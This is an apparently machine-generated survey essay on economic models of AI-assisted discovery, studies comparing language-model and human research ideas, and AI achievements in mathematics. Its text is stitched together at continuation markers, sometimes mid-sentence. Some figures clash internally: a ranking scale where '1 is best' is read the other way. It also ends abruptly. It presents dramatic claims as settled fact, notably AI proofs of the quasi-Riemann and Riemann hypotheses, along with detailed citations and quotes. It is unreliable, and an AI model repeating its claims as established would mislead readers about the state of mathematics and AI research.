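Researchers search a range around the best guess and succeed if the truth lies within it. The cost of the search rises with the square of the range's width. A search that covers 1.41 on either side of the guess succeeds 84% of the time at the midpoint of the gap of 4, but only 68% of the time two steps past the frontier.

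### Why a medium-sized step is best

Knowledge is valuable in this model because people use it to make decisions. A decision that relies on a guess with variance $\sigma^2$ is worth $1 - \sigma^2/q$, where $q$ measures how much error people can tolerate. If the variance exceeds $q$, they do better to leave things as they are, which is worth 0. With $q = 1$, the value of expanding knowledge depends on the length of the step like this:

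| Step past the frontier | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.15 |

The value of a step of length $d$, for steps of up to 4, is $d - d^2/6$. The first term counts the questions in the new gap, and the second subtracts the errors in guessing their answers. A longer step adds more questions but makes the guesses worse, so the value peaks at 3. A discovery extremely far away is worth about 1, because it helps only with the questions right next to it.

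In the model, answering the question midway between two known results adds 1.33 in value when the gap between them is 4 and 1.85 when it is 6. The best possible expansion beyond existing knowledge adds 1.50, so filling a gap is better once the gap is longer than about 4.3. The most valuable discoveries connect results that are far apart, but not too far.

### When a moonshot pays

Carnehl and Schneider define a moonshot as a step past the frontier that is longer than the step with the greatest immediate benefit, which is 3 when $q = 1$. A moonshot is a poor choice in the short run, but it leaves a wide gap that later researchers can fill more easily than they could push the frontier further.

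To solve the equations for one case, suppose the first discovery is certain to succeed and the parameter that scales all search costs is 1.

| | First step of 3 | First step of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first discovery | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| What the next researcher does | steps 2.1 past the frontier | works midway in the gap |
| Chance of success | 36% | 54% |
| Expected value of the next discovery | 0.49 | 1.00 |

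The moonshot yields 0.35 less now and 0.51 more in the next period, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values next period's gains at least about two-thirds as much as today's. Individual researchers won't choose it, because their reward depends only on their own discovery.

Carnehl and Schneider find that moonshots are worthwhile when research costs are moderate. If research is free, researchers already take the best step without help, so a moonshot only wastes value. If research is very expensive, later researchers will probably fail to fill the gap that the moonshot leaves.

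In *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, Gans (2026) objects to citing this model as a general argument for moonshots. In his version, research is free, and a planner who cares about the future never makes a long leap and then fills the gap. He compares sequences of three discoveries, weighting them 3, 2 and 1 because earlier discoveries are useful for longer. Three ordinary steps of length 3 have a total weighted value of 9, while a leap of length 6.2, a gap-filling discovery and an ordinary step total about 8.6. Gans concludes that a moonshot is only a second-best remedy for the effects of costly research.

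This corrects how people use the paper but doesn't refute it, since Carnehl and Schneider prove the same result when research is free. Experiments on large AI models are especially expensive, so the version with costs is more relevant to alignment.

### An AI that answers only between known points

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) adds an AI to the model. The AI gives a perfect answer to any question between two known results, as long as they are no further apart than its range, $X_A$. It is no help in wider gaps or past the frontier. Its users are decision-makers, such as doctors choosing a dose between two that researchers have tested. Scientists do not use it, but they earn more when their discoveries improve decisions, so they consider its range when choosing a question.

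A step within the AI's range is now worth its full length $d$, because the AI removes all the guessing errors in the new gap. If research is free and $q = 1$, scientists choose as follows:

| AI's range | Step scientists choose | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the AI's range is below 1.5, scientists ignore it, because staying within that range would mean shortening their steps too much. Between 1.5 and 3, they shorten their steps to match the range, which Gans calls "working to the AI". Above 3, they take longer steps than they would have taken without AI. Improving the range from 1.4 to 1.5 therefore halves the novelty of research, and novelty doesn't recover until the range has doubled. Within the model this is not a loss, because the less novel discovery is worth more once the AI fills in everything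 between it and existing knowledge.

Gans argues that scientists narrow their questions in this way only if the cost of research is low enough. That condition seems to be a mistake. If an AI's range is just short of the step scientists would otherwise choose, shortening the step slightly barely reduces their payoff and replaces a whole gap of rough guesses with perfect answers, so they will do it whatever the cost of research. With the cost parameter at 1, for example, scientists would choose a step of 2.1 without AI, and they narrow their questions for any AI range from about 1.0 up to 2.1. Their chance of success also rises from 36% to 48%, because a successful discovery is now worth more per unit of distance.

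The AI also changes which gaps are worth filling. Suppose researchers have tested a drug at 10 mg and 50 mg, and the AI can bridge gaps of up to 25 mg. The 40 mg gap is too wide, but a single test between 25 mg and 35 mg splits it into two gaps the AI can bridge. The AI can then estimate the drug's effect at every dose from 10 mg to 50 mg.

For the same reason, Gans argues that AI raises the value of moonshots. After a leap of up to twice the AI's range, one discovery in the middle makes the entire gap usable. However, two ordinary steps would cover at least as much ground and bring benefits sooner. A planner would need another reason to prefer the leap, such as research costs.

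### When scientists use the AI themselves

In another version of the paper, Gans also gives AI to scientists. This AI lowers the cost of research within established domains, so it encourages scientists to consolidate what is known, possibly in separate pockets. The effect on novelty therefore depends on who uses the AI. In *Growth in AI Knowledge*, Gans drops the assumption that AI answers are perfect and studies the trade-off between how wide a gap an AI can span and how accurate it is. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, modest AI in that model encourages incremental research, while extensive AI encourages exploration.

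The model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* itself gives a gloomier forecast for full automation. Firms choose how distant the ideas they combine should be, and AI helps them to combine distant ones. But the paper predicts that if AI does all the research tasks, firms will stop combining distant ideas altogether. This follows from how it defines the power of AI in research:

$$\lambda = m^{\phi} \, \alpha^{\kappa} (1-\alpha)^{1-\kappa}$$

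Here $m$ is the AI's productivity, $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it does, and $\phi$ and $\kappa$ are constants between 0 and 1. When $\alpha = 1$, the last factor is zero, so a fully automated laboratory has no power however good its AI is. For a given $m$, power peaks when $\alpha = \kappa$, so with $\kappa = 0.8$ the best share of automation is 80%. The paper justifies the formula with two real concerns, that AI steers researchers towards topics with plenty of data and that firms with similar AI tools duplicate each other's work. These are reasons to expect some harm from heavy automation, but they don't support the formula's assumption that a laboratory can't do without its last human researcher.

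### Searching combinations, with people as judges

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl developed the earlier model in which AI predicts the most promising combinations of ideas. In *AI in Science* (2026), they still regard searching huge spaces of combinations as the central difficulty of frontier science. Prediction can make this search much more productive without any new concept. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 candidate molecules work and a laboratory can test 100. Choosing at random finds 0.2 working molecules on average. If an AI ranks the candidates well enough to put half of the working ones in its top 100, the laboratory finds ten.

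They divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing something specific to test, and testing it. If $A$ is the stock of knowledge and $S$ the number of scientists, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \omega A S$$

where $\omega$ is the product of the productivities of the four stages. Because these multiply, an AI that made design ten times as productive would speed up the whole process tenfold, even if it did nothing for the other stages. That is generous, since it assumes that the people doing the tests can keep up with the designs. The returns also vary by field. Agrawal and colleagues contrast biology, which has abundant data, with physics, where anomalies are scarce, and they expect larger gains from design tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, than from tools that generate questions.

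They reserve an important role for human judgement, by which they mean roughly the ability to tell what matters, practically and ethically, about how things are or could be. Judgement includes weighing conflicting aims, guessing at causes and drawing analogies. They assume that it will remain hard for AI for about ten years, particularly where data are sparse, but do not rule out that AI will eventually acquire it. The conclusion that AI will assist scientists rather than replace them depends on this assumption.

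### Is it true that AI interpolates and people extrapolate?

None of these papers tests that division of labour. Gans supports it by citing critics who call language models stochastic parrots or "pastiche machines", and says this is the prevailing view. Agrawal and colleagues make it a working assumption that AI is weak where data are sparse.

The models don't show that people are good at extrapolating either. In the Brownian model, the best guess past the frontier is the last known answer, so guessing there takes no special skill. In Gans's model, scientists can expand knowledge because they can search, trying possible answers until one turns out to be right. The AI can't expand knowledge because it is assumed to be unable to search. An AI agent that runs its own experiments can search, and nothing in the mathematics would prevent it from working past the frontier.

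The assumption fits some systems well. Gans uses the example of AlphaFold, which is reliable for proteins that resemble known ones and less so for others. The assumption fits mathematics much worse. In 2025 Gans could describe mathematicians as choosing problems at the edge of what proof software could handle, but in 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It could still be said that these proofs filled gaps between known theorems, but then filling gaps can achieve much more than these models suggest.

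The meaning of "between" is also unclear outside the model. The model places questions on a line, so every question is either between two known results or past the last one. With many dimensions, almost everything new is outside the region that the known examples span, as in the experiments on image classifiers. Carnehl and Schneider intend their line to represent a single mature discipline, where a one-dimensional picture is more plausible. They treat discoveries that open a new field in a separate extension.

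A narrower assumption is easier to defend, that AI is unreliable on unfamiliar questions when no proof or experiment can check its answers. The proofs of 2026 don't contradict that. They also don't refute the claim that people are better at choosing questions, because people had posed the famous problems that were solved.

### What the models would predict for alignment

Suppose the assumption does hold, and let the line represent how capable an AI model is. The answer at each point is how well some safety technique works on a model of that capability. If researchers have tested the technique on a weak model and a strong one, an interpolating AI can estimate how well it works on those in between. But developers most need to know whether it will work on the next model, which is always past the frontier because it is more capable than any that exists. A moonshot is impossible here, because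 nobody can test a technique on a model that hasn't been built. Carnehl and Schneider's model would therefore support increasing capability in small steps and testing at each one, since uncertainty grows with distance past the last test.

Many other alignment questions do lie in gaps between known results. For example, researchers may know how a monitoring method performs on two kinds of task and want to know how it performs on a third that resembles both. An AI that could answer such questions would make many experiments unnecessary, and researchers could spend the time on questions it can't answer.

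In Gans's model, alignment researchers would choose experiments that let developers rely on AI for everything between the known results. While the AI could fill gaps of moderate size, the experiments would be closer together and less novel than without it. This might be welcome for testing increasingly capable models, but not for finding a new approach to alignment, because researchers would have less reason to try anything far from existing methods. If AI mainly made familiar research easier for alignment researchers themselves, the field would produce many variations on existing methods, and would continue to do so even as the AI improved.

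The prediction also depends on everyone knowing the AI's range. Suppose the range is 2 but developers believe it is 5. They will then trust the AI's answers across a gap of 5, even though the variance in the middle is 1.25, above the tolerance of 1. Without the AI, they would have known not to act on so poor a guess. In alignment this mistake could be hard to notice, because a technique that fails on an untested model may still appear to work.

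Agrawal and colleagues' model implies that AI would speed up empirical alignment research most, since it can generate many candidate methods and experiments can show which ones work. People would still decide which questions matter and whether an experiment is informative about the danger they are worried about. Progress would also depend on how many alignment researchers know how to use AI well, because in the model better AI brings larger gains when a larger share of researchers have that skill. Agrawal and colleagues would expect the smallest gains in conceptual research, where data are sparse and most of the job is judging the work.

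## How new and how good are the research ideas that language models propose?

Economists who model AI in science mostly assume that it performs poorly far from known results. Researchers have tested something close to this assumption by asking language models for research ideas and comparing those ideas with people's. Models readily propose combinations that nobody has published, but they often repeat the same few ideas. In the largest experiment of its kind, their ideas did much worse when carried out than when judged as proposals.

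These experiments tend to merge three questions: whether an idea is new compared with what people have already written, whether it turns out to be good when somebody tries it, and whether anyone can tell beforehand. Reviewers who score a proposal for novelty and promise are giving their opinion on the first two questions, and how reliable that opinion is depends on how well people can judge ideas before trying them.

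### Ideas on paper and in practice

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran the first large blind comparison of AI and human research ideas. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49 natural language processing researchers proposed ideas on the same seven topics, and 79 expert reviewers scored them. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, according to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference was not significant.

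*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the agent generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest, whereas each person contributed a single idea. The comparison was therefore not between typical ideas. Ranking a large pool is a reasonable way to use a machine that produces ideas with little effort, but it selects for ideas that a ranking program scores highly.

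The same team then had 43 researchers carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, assigned at random (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
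|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance.

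The researchers who carried out the ideas don't seem to have made them worse, because they changed only experimental details and never the core method. For six of the AI proposals, they replaced evaluation by people, such as native speakers, with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. The more important cause seems to be that reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it did. The selection process may also have contributed, because choosing the few most promising-looking ideas out of thousands will include some that only look promising.

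All the ideas were about ways to prompt language models, and the agent used a model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### The same few ideas

A model's ideas can look varied within one conversation but repeat across separate ones. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of fitness products. Ten ideas from one conversation make an inventive list, but the same products recur over a hundred fresh conversations.

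Research ideas show a similar pattern. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, classified every human and AI idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it used. Only 12% of the human ideas aimed to bridge disconnected lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the ideas from each model. In two models examined more closely, "integrate" was the main operation in 34% of ideas, compared with 2% of the human ones. "Replace" was the main operation in 1% of those models' ideas and 9% of the human ones.

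A paper that replaces one known component with another is also a recombination, so this result is not strong evidence that only models recombine. The models overuse the most obvious form of recombination, joining two things together. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for gaps across the papers, but the preference remained when Chen and colleagues tried other wordings. The two models' ideas also resembled each other more than either model's resembled the human idea, so using several models is not a reliable way to get variety.

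Models also stay close to the papers they start with. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured the distance between ideas and an agent's starting papers. The average distance was 0.322 for AI ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same starting papers. The human papers were farther away in all twelve fields.

The cause of this sameness is unclear. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces it back to base models, which have had only pre-training, and cites conflicting findings on whether later training makes it worse. Letting models reason at length before answering didn't help. When Chen and colleagues tried this with two models, the share of bridging ideas rose from 50% to 71% for one and from 52% to 59% for the other. Giving the models summaries of whole papers instead of abstracts didn't help either.

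Assigning a topic can make a model's proposals more novel. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals and measured how much of each was absent from similar proposals. For one model working on machine-learning systems, this share was 32% when the model chose its own topic and 74% when the researchers assigned one. It rose to 78% when the model could also read earlier proposals, close to the 85% for human papers.

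### Searching for ideas that researchers would miss

A more elaborate remedy is to have something other than the language model choose which ideas to combine. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) look for ideas they call "alien", which make sense but are unlikely to occur to any existing group of researchers.

The researchers started with 16,068 papers on language models from major conferences between 2017 and 2025. A language model summarised the methods in each paper and split the summary into short statements, about 82,000 in all. A clustering program grouped similar statements into 273 recurring ideas, or "atoms", which are building blocks in this report's sense. One atom is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. The average paper contains 3.4 atoms.

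Two small models, trained from scratch, then score any set of atoms $S$. The coherence model learned to predict a paper's next atom from its other atoms, so its score is high for sets that could plausibly appear in one paper:

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The availability model estimates whether anyone is in a position to think of the combination. In training, it saw each author's atoms split into two groups and learned which groups belonged to the same person. To score a new set, it finds the ten closest of about 40,000 authors and takes the median similarity, so that one unusually versatile author can't make a combination count as available. Unavailability $U$ is the negative of this score. After putting both scores on a common scale, the sampler ranks sets by

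$$F_\beta(S) = (1-\beta)\, z_C(S) + \beta\, z_U(S)$$

With $\beta = 0$ it picks the sets that most resemble papers, and with $\beta = 1$ it picks those that researchers are least likely to think of. Artiles and colleagues used $\beta = 0.7$, scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms and kept the top 300. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote up each of these as a research idea.

For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the full list of atoms and asked for novel, feasible sets of three. Each model chose 300 sets in separate requests and another 300 in a single request. The first column of figures below estimates how many truly different ideas each group of 300 contains. If a group were just three unrelated sets repeated many times, the estimate would be 3.

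| Who chose the 300 sets | Effective number of different ideas | Share with two or more atoms in common with another idea |
|---|---|---|
| Alien sampler | 225 | 51% |
| Claude, single request | 198 | 82% |
| Gemini, single request | 183 | 94% |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97 | 94% |
| Claude, separate requests | 57 | 96% |
| Random choice | 250 | 8% |

In separate requests, Claude put sparse autoencoders in 43% of its sets, and Gemini did so in 26%. Asking for all 300 sets at once more than tripled the variety of Claude's choices, presumably because it could see what it had already picked. Much of the sameness therefore comes from asking afresh each time, and is easy to avoid. But variety is worth having only if the ideas are also good, since random choice gives the most variety.

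The evidence on quality is thinner. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees each read four ideas, one from each of the sampler, Claude, Gemini and random choice. The sampler and Claude both scored 4.03, random combinations 3.75 and Gemini 3.68. With ten ideas per method, these differences could easily be due to chance. One likely reason random combinations did about as well as Gemini's is that Claude wrote up every combination and can make almost any of them sound reasonable.

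Artiles and colleagues then put the same 40 ideas through an automated research system, which ran small experiments and wrote reports. GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs. On a scale where 1 is best, the sampler's reports had an average rank of 0.63, Claude's 0.57, Gemini's 0.50 and the random ones 0.30, so the random ideas came clearly last once there were results to judge. On a separate set of comparisons, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other (58%). The experiments also shifted Claude's ideas back toward a familiar topic, with two of its ten ideas concerning interpretability at the start and eight by the end.

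The sampler thus gives more variety with no visible loss of quality, but the samples are small. Two authors also co-founded the company that funded the work and sells research-discovery tools.

### A test on the papers of 2025

Artiles and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict real research. They rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible sets of three. They then compared the 10,000 highest-ranked sets, less than 1% of the total, with the 2,424 different three-atom sets found in papers from 2025.

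The list made using coherence alone contained 762 of the 2,424 sets, which is 35.9 times the roughly 21 that random choice would have found. But 733 of the 762 were not new combinations, because their three atoms had already appeared together in an earlier paper. Of the 1,411 sets whose atoms had never appeared together, the list contained 29, or 2.35 times chance. Giving unavailability some weight ($\beta = 0.4$) raised this to 40, or 3.24 times chance.

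The relevant figure for whether a program can find new combinations is 3.24, which is modest. The list missed 1,371 of the 1,411 new combinations. At $\beta = 0.7$, the setting that generated the ideas, it found only 10 of the 2,424 sets, half of what random choice would find. This doesn't show that the sampler's ideas are bad, because the sampler looks for ideas that researchers are unlikely to have, and any idea in a 2025 paper is one that somebody did have. We therefore can't learn much about the ideas it is designed to find from a test against published papers, and Artiles and colleagues describe their test as an early proxy.

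A program with a fixed list of atoms can produce new sets of those atoms but never a new atom. The 2025 data give a rough idea of how much this matters over one year. When Artiles and colleagues matched statements from 2025 papers to the older atoms, 26% did not fit any atom closely enough. However, they had set the threshold so that 20% of the older statements would not fit either, which leaves an excess of only about six percentage points. That may overestimate the share of new concepts, because the older statements had helped to define the atoms and would therefore fit them better. It may also underestimate it, because a new concept worded like an old one would count as a match. At this level of detail, most of what language-model researchers did in 2025 used atoms that the field already had.

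### Compared with what people did next

Zhong and colleagues ran a larger test against later papers. They let models search only literature from before 2026, then compared the models' proposals with papers published between January and August 2026. The match between proposals and papers was 26% as strong as the match among the papers themselves for cited literature, and 18% as strong for ideas. Some of the gap comes from comparing 300 proposals at a time with thousands of papers, but the proposals still matched far less well when the models generated as many as there were papers.

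Models found the problems that people worked on more often than they found people's solutions. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports the same tendency. Its automated researchers fully recovered 24% of checklist items about a paper's problem, but only 5% of those about its method. Both results measure agreement with people, which is different from quality. In Zhong and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings.

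Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest on expected success, at 47, compared with 54 for those that matched one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than opportunities people overlooked.

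That conclusion is too strong. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the conclusion relies on the kind of prediction that failed in Si and colleagues' experiment. The comparison also favours people, because their ideas had already been tried, and ideas that fail are less likely to become papers. The reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so the blinding worked poorly. None of the six models was among the strongest available.

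### Can anyone tell before trying?

Si and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether experts can predict how an idea will turn out, because the same ideas were scored before and after the projects were carried out. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few projects, neither figure differs reliably from zero, but a clear positive correlation should have appeared if experts could predict outcomes well.

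Reviewers also have trouble separating the three questions. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts voted on pairs of AI proposals, and the resulting scores for novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality all correlated above 0.95. The paper attributes this to a general reasoning ability that makes some models better at everything. An equally possible explanation is that experts form one impression of a proposal and let it influence every score.

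Model judges have their own weaknesses. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models gave reasons much like those of experts but quite different novelty scores. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 leading models on 1,099 real research proposals and found that the models often rated unsound ideas as sound. *HindSight* (2026) scored ideas by how well they matched later papers, and one system's ideas tended to score lower when a model judge considered them more novel (a correlation of −0.29). The judge may still have been right, since an original idea that nobody has pursued would also score zero.

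Language models can still be trained to predict research results with some success. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) trained a system to choose which of two ideas would do better on standard benchmarks. In a test of how well this skill generalises, it was right 63.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is useful for deciding which ideas to try first. When experiments need few resources, researchers can test the ideas directly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) did this with 30 ideas from human safety researchers, as a baseline for the ideas of AI agents.

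Judging proposals in advance matters more for alignment work that nobody can test directly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked in pairs, counting only judgements they felt strongly about. It was 77% on 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of those 92 pairs, and most other models did about as well as guessing.

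These figures measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong about what would work. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model used little computation. The objection about computation has some merit, because Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested whether models could plan experiments rather than judge them. Models saw the main finding of an alignment paper and had 64 attempts to guess the follow-up experiments. Together they found all eight for one paper but only two of seven for another. Results varied more between papers than between models, though the test covered only four papers. Five of the seven experiments in the hardest paper involved inoculation prompting, a technique that asks for bad behaviour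 during training so that the model is less likely to show it later. The technique already existed, so the models missed a combination of existing ideas rather than a new concept, although some of them may have been trained before it was published.

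## What has recombination by AI achieved in mathematics?

Mathematics avoids the main difficulty in judging research ideas because a patient person or a computer can check a proof step by step. At the start of 2026, AI systems were solving minor problems by standard methods. By November they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians had long expected one major result along the way to require new concepts, but its proof combined existing ones.

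### From an anecdote to a counterexample

In early 2025 Cole Wyeth, a researcher in AI theory, wrote on the forum LessWrong that language models had not produced a single new insight or connection in any area of science. The alignment researcher Abram Demski answered with a second-hand story about a chemist who could not get a step of a synthesis to work. A language model suggested what was going wrong and how to change the set-up, and the change fixed the problem. The chemist could not find the idea anywhere online, though that does not prove it was missing from the training data. This was roughly the state of the evidence at the time.

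A year later there were enough solved problems to see a pattern. Many came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems that Paul Erdős posed. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that the more novel solutions needed more human work. The solutions that AI found entirely by itself were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and often someone had already published a very similar result.

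Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives examples of how hard it was to distinguish finding an existing solution from inventing a new one. On Christmas morning 2025, two young enthusiasts posted what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. Within hours, somebody pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

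The result that broke this pattern concerned the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. If you place $n$ points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A square grid does well if you pick the right distance to call "one". Since $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, which makes about eight such pairs per point. Larger grids allow better choices, and the number of pairs grows like

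$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $c$. The exponent creeps down towards 1, so the count grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

Most mathematicians believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary integers. Nobody had successfully applied those tools to this problem before. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

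This was a very good recombination. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Gowers later remarked that the model had relied on highly non-trivial mathematics that people had produced. But four mathematicians, including Bloom, then applied related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about how slowly the sums and products of a set of numbers can both grow. An idea that helps solve other problems is arguably a new building block, even if it consists entirely of old ones.

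### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers thin out in a predictable way on average, and the Riemann hypothesis concerns how far they stray from that average. It is a statement about the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers $s$ where this sum does not converge. In the words of the Clay Mathematics Institute, the hypothesis is that all the "non-obvious" zeros have real part 1/2. If no zero has a real part above $\theta$, then the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to $x$ is off by at most about $x^\theta$, ignoring much smaller factors.

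The quasi-Riemann hypothesis makes the weaker claim that some $\theta$ below 1 works. There are about $4 \times 10^{97}$ primes below $10^{100}$. The full hypothesis would limit the error in estimating that count to around $10^{50}$. A $\theta$ of 0.9, for example, would limit it to around $10^{90}$, which is far larger but still tiny next to the total. Before October 2026, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

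On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 papers, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would have to introduce new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists who worked through the proof found no new concepts in it, but new connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He was well placed to judge, because the proof relied partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered. Radziwiłł said that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

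This is the best piece of evidence in mathematics that recombination can solve deep problems. The problem was important, experts had said what kind of idea a solution would need, and people who understand the proof say it didn't need one.

### The Riemann hypothesis itself

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof without an ordinary paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, guesses that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. Within a day, independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers, and it passed.

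The theorem is true, but it is much harder to say what kind of ideas its proof uses. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to the study of symmetry.

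*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online atlas of the Lean code, gives the overall shape:

1. Take a certain sum over prime powers that tracks how far the primes stray from their average. Show that it stays below about $x^{1/2}$ across stretches of numbers from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, for arbitrarily large $Y$.
2. Show that a zero with real part above 1/2 would be incompatible with that limit.
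3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs around 1/2, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

Steps 2 and 3 are well understood. The difficulty is all in step 1, which uses chains of about $\sqrt{x}$ "theta lifts", established constructions that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which makes the proof sound like an adaptation. Sergei Stepanov had found an argument for a version of the hypothesis in a different number system. His argument depends on counting how many times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and this led to chains of theta lifts as a substitute for the missing count. Claude suggested how long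 the chain should be. If this account is right, the proof replaces one part of a known argument with an enormous number of copies of a known construction. But Alpöge also describes some of the ideas in the simplified setting as new, and experts told Quanta Magazine that they could not make sense of his outline.

Some of the later work makes the proof easier to read. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* links to a 265-page guide in the language of classical number theory. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove, but this is a gap in the guide, not in the Lean proof. Plus Maths' *Jack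 Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that by 1 December hundreds of mathematicians were crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the proof.

Nobody can say whether step 1 contains a new concept until people can follow it. The shortened proof might be a good place to look for one. If Sernau and colleagues shortened it by naming recurring constructions, those constructions would be natural candidates for new building blocks under a description-length test like DreamCoder's.

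It's also unclear how much of the credit belongs to recombination by AI, since Alpöge chose the starting point and guided the AI. Quanta Magazine reports that, unlike most recent AI results, the proof seemed to need the expertise of the person guiding it. AI's claim to credit is clearer for the unit distance counterexample, which Gowers thought nobody should credit to a human.

### Why experts misjudged what a problem needed

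Forecasts of when AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis were badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that the forecasting site Metaculus put an AI proof around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Those forecasts were about timing, and the record of predictions about what kind of idea a proof would require is more mixed than it first looks.

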